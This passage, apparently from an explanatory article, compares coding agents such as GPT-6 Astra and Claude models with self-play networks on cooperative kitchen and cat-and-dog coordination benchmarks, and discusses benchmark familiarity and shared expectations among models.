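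The share of the score that agents give up to be understood also differs between the two tasks. In that kitchen, self-play networks scored 154 with their own partners, and GPT-6 Astra's programs scored 138, about a tenth less. In cat-and-dog, removing the wall gives up half of the 10 points that a shared code would earn.

Familiarity with the benchmarks may have helped the coding agents, but it can't fully explain their scores. GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six kitchen layouts, while both Claude models that the researchers questioned named all six. In two new layouts, the coding agents scored 45 to 69 and 59 to 77 between runs, compared with 31 and 36 for self-play networks. It is harder to rule out that the models share expectations about how a sensible cook behaves, since they learned from much of the same text. Programs written by different models also worked well together, but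 that test can't rule out expectations common to all the models.

Neither study tested the cat-and-dog game with coding agents that could refine their programs. In self-play tests of that game, a program that uses the light as a code would score 10 points, and one that removes the wall would score 5. An agent would have to submit the wall-removing program despite its lower score, because it had been told that its partner would be a stranger.
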